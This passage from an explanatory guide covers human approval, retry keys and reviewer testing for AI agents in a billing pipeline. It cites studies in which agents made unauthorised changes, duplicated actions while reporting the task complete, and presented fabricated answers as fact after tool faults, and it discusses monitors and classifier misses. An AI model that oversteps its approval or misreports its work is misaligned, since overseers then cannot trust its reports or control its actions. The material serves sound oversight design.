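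One fixed rule caused about half of the disagreement on translations. It skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terms and structure, and people had changed about 63% of the passages it added. The ledger recorded which rule settled each case, so the researchers could trace the disagreement to this rule.

The data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the figures show how often similar cases recur, not how many approvals a company could validly reuse. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their design with a deployed approval system. Their evaluation supports the feasibility of producing the records, but not the claim that the records prevent more harm than existing controls.

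The billing company should never reuse approvals for database commands. Running the same correction twice would do harm, and reusing approvals would save little work if exact repeats are as rare as they were for code.

### Edits, expiry and silence

If the engineer edits the command, her approval has to cover the edited version. In a guarded commit, software applies her edit and stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result. Only the result may run. If the agent made the edit from her comment instead, it would produce a version she hasn't seen.

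An approval should also expire and work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats approval as a one-use right to a specific result. The software marks the right as used before the first outside effect, so a retry or a second copy of the program cannot use it again. If the approval has expired or the state it depended on has changed, the attempt fails before it has any outside effect.

The pipeline needs one time limit for the reviewer to answer and another for using the approval. The second limit should reflect how long the action stays reversible. The company can restore the invoice table until 18:00, so approvals that expire at 17:00 leave staff at least an hour to notice a mistake. A very short limit blocks valid work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's load tests, almost no approved write finished within a tenth of a second, mainly because of delays in the program that sent the requests.

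A reviewer may also withdraw an approval. Telling the agent about the withdrawal helps some models more than others. In Santos-Grueiro's simulated services, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs when approval or another condition changed without notice, and in 1 of 36 when it received notice. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the count fell only from 26 to 15. A notice can arrive too late, so the executing component still has to check that the approval stands.

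If nobody answers in time, *Right to History* treats the request as rejected, and OpenAI advises developers of security-testing agents to block an action if its review times out or becomes unavailable. The LangGraph framework waits indefinitely by default, while an example from the hosting company Cloudflare sets a seven-day limit for an expense claim. Seven days would be far too long for the database command, because the invoices would have changed by then.

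Blocking an action until someone approves it can cause harm. Suppose the faulty billing program will charge everyone again at midnight and nobody has answered a request to deploy the repair. If the pipeline only waits, more customers will be double billed. The company can decide in advance that in that case the pipeline will postpone the billing run, which staff can restart in the morning.

AWS advises involving a second reviewer when the first is absent, but both may eventually approve, and the pipeline might then run the command twice. To prevent this, the two requests should share one identifier, and the first valid decision should close both. The second reviewer also needs the authority the policy requires. Otherwise, letting a request time out would be a way to get a more lenient reviewer.

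### Repeating a request after an uncertain result

An approved action can still happen twice. Suppose the company tries to refund 20 dollars to customer 17's card and the payment service doesn't respond in time. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the service may have paid and its response may have been lost. The agent sees the same timeout in each case.

Looking up the payment before retrying a refund works if the original refund has already gone through or never will. It fails if the original request is still on its way, because the agent finds no refund and sends another request, and then the original arrives too. Careful reasoning can't prevent this, because the agent can't tell in time whether the original request is delayed or will never go through.

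Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action, using nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When an action had taken effect but the response was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. They caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes when the request was still in transit, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. These agents were told to do everything exactly once. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

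The remedy is a *request key*, a unique label that the pipeline sends with the request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out at most one request per key. If the first request has already paid customer 17, the retry gets the original result back. If the retry arrives first, the delayed original has no effect. In Li's experiment, offering keys on every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made a new key for the retry. The pipeline should therefore create and attach the key, so that the agent cannot change it.

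*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. A retry that falls in the next period would get a different key and lose the protection. In a guarded commit, the key comes from the approval record, so every retry under one approval has the same key. But if that approval expires before it is clear whether the first refund went through, a new approval would produce a new key and might lead to a second refund.

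The billing company can avoid both problems by building the key from the purpose of the payment, such as "March correction, customer 17, refund". The company keeps that key until it knows what happened to the first request. Li's simulated billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount, so a person can find out why the amount changed. The mailing needs one key per customer, so that restarting it halfway doesn't send anyone the same apology twice.

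*Verified Tool Calls* says that when a service accepts no keys, checking before each retry leaves a small window for duplicates. Li's results suggest that the window can be large when requests are slow. Waiting longer helps if the maximum delay is known. When requests always took 90 seconds, 99% of episodes were correct with a two-minute wait. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% were correct even with an hour's wait, compared with 94% when the software attached keys automatically. Without a key or a known maximum delay, the pipeline should stop and ask a person to settle the outcome with the provider.

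### From the first approval to the second

With these protections, the agent's late correction to the database command takes a different course.

| Time | Event | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The engineer approves version 3, which changes 2,860 invoices | Version 3, one use, until 17:00 |
| 14:24 | The agent adds the missing customers and submits version 4 | The pipeline cancels the approval |
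| 14:24 | The executing component finds a different hash and writes nothing | None |
| 14:26 | The check rejects version 4, because 410 of its new amounts differ from what the repaired program would charge | None |
| 14:31 | Version 5 ends the range just before midnight and passes the check | Requested |
| 14:50 | The engineer sees the 35 added invoices and approves version 5, which changes 2,895 | Version 5, one use, until 17:00 |
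| 14:51 | The executing component confirms the hashes, the policy and the expiry time, then changes the invoices | Used |

The pipeline cancels the first approval at 14:24 because versions 3 and 5 overlap. Running both would subtract the old plan's price twice for 2,860 customers. At 14:51, the pipeline stores the new amounts and marks the approval as used in the same database transaction. If the connection fails before the component receives confirmation, a retry stops if the approval is marked as used. Otherwise, nothing was written and the retry can safely run.

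The second review takes the engineer another five minutes, or less if the file highlights what changed since version 3. Work can also continue after a block. When Santos-Grueiro's added check refused writes in LangChain, the four larger models first read the current data in all 20 runs, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

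## Testing the pipeline and changing its limits

Most of the numbers behind the billing company's limits are assumptions or come from other systems. Its retry limit is based on repair rates for short Python problems, and its case for the engineer's review assumes a catch rate of 60%. The company can replace these numbers with its own by planting faults whose right answer it knows and recording what happens to them. All figures about the company are again illustrative.

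### Tests before release

The company runs the first tests on a copy of the pipeline that cannot reach live systems. For each test, the company plants one fault and specifies in advance how the run should respond.

| Stage | Planted fault | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fault report | It contradicts the company's terms | The run stops and asks a person which is right |
| Code repair | The source folder is read-only | The agent hands the case over without attempting a repair |
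| Ordinary tests | A wrong total that no permitted edit can correct | An engineer takes over after three repairs |
| Held-out check | The repair works only for the forty known customers | An engineer takes over after the first failure |
| Trial run | The database returns half the affected invoices and no error | A check rejects the command |
| Approval | The reviewer never answers | A second reviewer gets the request, and nothing runs without an approval |
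| Execution | One date in the command changes after approval | The database stays as it was |
| Refund | The payment service pays, but its reply is lost | The customer gets one refund |

Several of these outcomes, such as the stop after three repairs, depend only on ordinary software, so a single failure is a defect to fix before release. When an outcome depends on a model's judgement, the company needs repeated runs to measure how often the outcome is wrong.

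Testers can easily forget to test for incomplete data, such as a database that returns half the invoices, because nothing visibly breaks. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with planted tool faults. The agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of runs, presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%, and admitted failure or gave no result in the rest. The share of wrong or unsupported answers presented as fact rose to 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete data. It was 15.3% when the system denied access to a file, and 78.1% of those runs failed openly. In one case, an agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows.

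Retries don't help much with such faults. AgentCheck, a tool by Mazumder and Lia (2026), records the responses an agent gets from its tools and then reruns the agent with one response altered. For the weakest of five agents, adding retries raised success on some timeouts from 30% to 100%. But with out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four of ten cases, whatever the remedy. The billing pipeline therefore needs a check that compares the number of invoices in the trial run with a separate count.

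The tester also has to confirm that each fault took effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) excludes 226 of 1,920 trials for the same reason. Counting these runs as successes would make the pipeline look safer than it is. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that a later tool result may reveal a fault in time, too late or never. If nothing the agent could read revealed the fault, the pipeline needs a new check, because a more careful agent would have failed too.

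### Measuring the reviewer's catch rate

Companies have tested automatic monitors with planted faults more often than they have tested the human reviewers who handle the monitors' alerts. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no published test of these reviewers at AI companies. They propose measuring the share of planted faults that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers.

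Suppose the billing company plants 40 faulty database commands among the engineer's requests, and she stops 10. Her measured catch rate is 25%, but another 40 faults could give a different figure. A standard range for a measured share, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured share, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 40, the interval runs from 14% to 40%.

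This result rules out the assumed 60% catch rate, but it doesn't show whether the review is worthwhile. The engineer needs to catch 20% of errors for the review to break even, and 20% lies inside the interval. The company should keep the decision point for now, improve the evidence file and test again. If the engineer then stops 24 of 40 new faults, the interval is 45% to 74%, which is clearly better. Forty faults are enough to detect an improvement that large, but estimating a 25% catch rate to within five percentage points would take nearly 290.

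The calculation treats every fault as a separate trial with the same chance of discovery. If the 40 faults include ten wrong date ranges, she may have caught all ten and nothing else, so the company should also count her catches separately for each kind of fault. Her results are also weak evidence of a colleague's catch rate.

After release, the company can plant one faulty command a day among those the engineer reviews. Her twelve plans and twelve commands take 84 minutes, so one more command at five minutes just fits into her 90 minutes. At that rate, planting 40 faults takes eight weeks. The pipeline must be unable to run a planted command even if she approves it, and it should tell her that the command was faulty as soon as she has decided.

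### What airports and laboratories have found

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the inserted items. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Reviewers of database commands may do much worse, since screeners train for one visual task and get frequent feedback on it.

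Planted faults may use up attention the reviewer needs for real ones, but they can also improve attention, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and told the students the answer after each, the students found more of the other Ts, with no detectable rise in false alarms. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

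The benefit did not extend to a different target. When students searched for both T and O but every planted letter was a T, they got no better at finding O. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. An engineer who sees only planted date errors may likewise learn to look for date errors. The company should vary the planted faults and add new kinds after real incidents. However, letter searches that last seconds are weak evidence about a five-minute review.

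Staff may also learn to recognise planted tests. Screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study judged that 34% of the inserted images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items inserted among loose objects in a tray but only 8% for those inserted into bags, so careful planting makes a large difference. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a Houston laboratory that planted 973 cases in its ordinary work from 2015 to 2018. Analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 they completed, in some cases because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer's.

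Tests are harder to keep secret when colleagues run them. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items through airport checkpoints. Local staff ran the tests until the security agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and officials suspected that the local ones had not stayed secret. Similarly, *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests of forensic analysts may inflate their accuracy.

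The billing company should therefore have someone outside the engineer's team prepare the faults, preferably from old mistakes. After each decision, the pipeline can prompt her to say whether she suspected a test. If she recognised 3 of her 10 catches as planted, she caught 7 of the other 37 faults, or 19%. Her catch rate for real faults may be even lower, because knowing that tests exist can make people more careful.

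### What to measure in use

| Measure | How to calculate it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted faults stopped ÷ planted faults | Separately for each kind of fault; real faults may be harder |
| False alarm rate | Acceptable requests rejected ÷ all acceptable requests, after a second look at rejections | A rise alongside the catch rate may mean reviewers just reject more |
| Repairs gained per retry | Correct repairs in a round ÷ failures entering it | Below the break-even point of the stopping rule, the limit should come down |
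| Late passes found faulty | Faulty passes ÷ passes audited, for each round | A high share in the third round calls for a stronger check or a lower limit |
| Waiting time | From action to alert, alert to review, and review to remedy | The longest part needs attention first |
| Harm found afterwards | Refunds, complaints and restored data, with the age of each error | A fall may mean fewer errors or less searching |

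Waiting time needs to be measured in three parts because a remedy can be slow even when the review is fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident in which a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The company should also track how much human review the pipeline needs to reach a given quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To make 76% of results reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

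A count of blocked actions is a poor substitute for these measures. Vorwerck cites the blocks in about 10% of sessions at Gusto as evidence that the classifier is useful, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms. Missing data can also mislead. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no results from their planted X-ray images in 2013. The company should record a month's missing results as unknown, not as zero errors.

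### How much a clean record proves

At twelve repairs a day, the billing company completes 300 in 25 working days. Suppose none has led to a known error. If each repair has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, and every error comes to light, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

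(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When the number of cases n is large, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The actual error rate could be far lower than the bound.

If people notice only a share c of errors, the chance that a repair is wrong and somebody notices is p × c. The bound becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ c

If reviewers had the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers, 300 cases with no detected errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 7% (0.0099 ÷ 0.136). At that rate, the company would have about 22 faulty repairs that nobody had noticed.

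The bound assumes that cases are independent. One command that changes 2,895 invoices counts as a single case, because one mistake can spoil them all. The error rate must also stay the same, so cases handled by an older model don't count towards a new model's record. And every error must have the same chance of discovery. If nobody ever notices a wrong tax rate, no number of clean cases can put a limit on how often that error occurs. The catch rate is also uncertain. The 14% to 40% measured for the engineer gives bounds from 7% down to 2.5%.

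Thorough audits give more information than a long period without reported errors. Suppose an accountant who catches 95% of errors recalculates the results of 60 randomly chosen repairs and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is about 5%, lower than the 7% from 300 unaudited cases.

### When to loosen a limit

The company should change one limit at a time, so that it can trace the effect, and base each change on its own measurements.

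Removing a decision point makes sense when the work is so reliable that the review costs more than it saves. If a review costs $40 and catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $20,000, the review breaks even when one command in 300 is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower, the company needs about 900 commands in a row that were correct when the agent proposed them, confirmed by audits that miss nothing. That takes 75 working days. The plan review costs $10 and catches half of the faults, which waste $200 each, so its break-even rate is 10%, and 29 sound plans in a row are enough to show that the fault rate is lower.

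The company should then reduce the reviews to a random sample before ending them, because the sample will reveal a later rise in errors. If one mistake could ruin the company, it should keep the decision point no matter how much removing it would save on average.

*Raising the retry limit* from three to four requires evidence about fourth attempts, which the agent cannot make under the present limit. The company can collect this evidence by letting the agent try a fourth repair on a separate copy while an engineer handles the case as usual. Under the costs assumed earlier, and with a check that accepts 1% of faulty repairs, a fourth attempt is worthwhile if it repairs at least 12% of the remaining failures. With about four such cases a week, 50 trials take three months. Eleven correct repairs in those trials would give an interval of 13% to 35% for the repair rate, just enough to justify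 the change. An engineer has to confirm that the repairs are correct, because the check can accept faulty ones.

A log of approved requests is not enough evidence for widening a permission, because tired reviewers may have approved them without checking carefully. Suppose the agent often asks to edit the shared rounding function. The company can grant write access to the file containing that function, for one month, in the agent's copy of the code. Before doing so, it should test whether the new access lets the agent reach the tests, the credentials or the permission rules, and confirm that every program using the function has its own tests.

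Anthropic loosened Claude Code's approval requirements in stages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), customers on one paid plan got auto mode as a preview on 24 March, and all Claude Code users could choose it by 10 July. In August it became the default for individual and team plans. Large companies still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

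Before changing the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research test the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The billing company should likewise rerun old tests after every change, along with the test that prompted the change.

Starting with volunteers limits the damage from a bad change, but the results may not apply to people who later get auto mode by default and may do riskier work.

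Some customers have relaxed human approval for only part of their work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the vehicle-software company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each code review himself before it goes to another team. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He also said that letting everyone build their own workflows without usage records would be very dangerous. In both cases, a person still decides whether the review or message goes to someone else, though these are a vendor's customer stories and don't measure safety.

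### When to tighten it again

The company should require strong evidence before loosening a limit, but a good reason for doubt is enough to restore the old one. It can decide on the triggers in advance.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before loosening again |
|---|---|---|
| An incident or a near miss | Restore the earlier limit, even if the cause is unknown | Repair the cause and plant similar faults to test the repair |
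| A new model | Restore all the earlier limits and start a new record | Repeat the release tests and collect new cases |
| A new kind of task, such as billing in a second currency | Apply the earlier limits to that task only | Collect the same evidence for the new task |
| A measure crosses its threshold | Restore the limit that the measure supports | Find the cause and measure again |

A new model needs to be tested in the pipeline even if it scores better on benchmarks, because models from the same family can differ greatly in when they escalate. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* puts model changes in its highest risk tier, together with increases in autonomy and new categories of tool. Changes in this tier need automatic tests and the agreement of both a technical lead and a business owner. Minor changes to a prompt's wording need only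 the automatic tests.

AWS also recommends reversing a change automatically when quality falls below a set threshold, and testing the reversal every quarter. The billing company can store each set of limits as a numbered version, so the engineer on duty at night can restore the previous one without working out which settings to change.

Restoring or adding a decision point takes time from other reviews. Suppose a faulty release leads the company to require the engineer's approval before every deployment, and each approval takes five minutes. Each repair then needs twelve minutes of her time, including the plan and the database command. With one planted fault a day, she can handle seven repairs in her 90 minutes instead of twelve. The other five have to wait or go to a second engineer.
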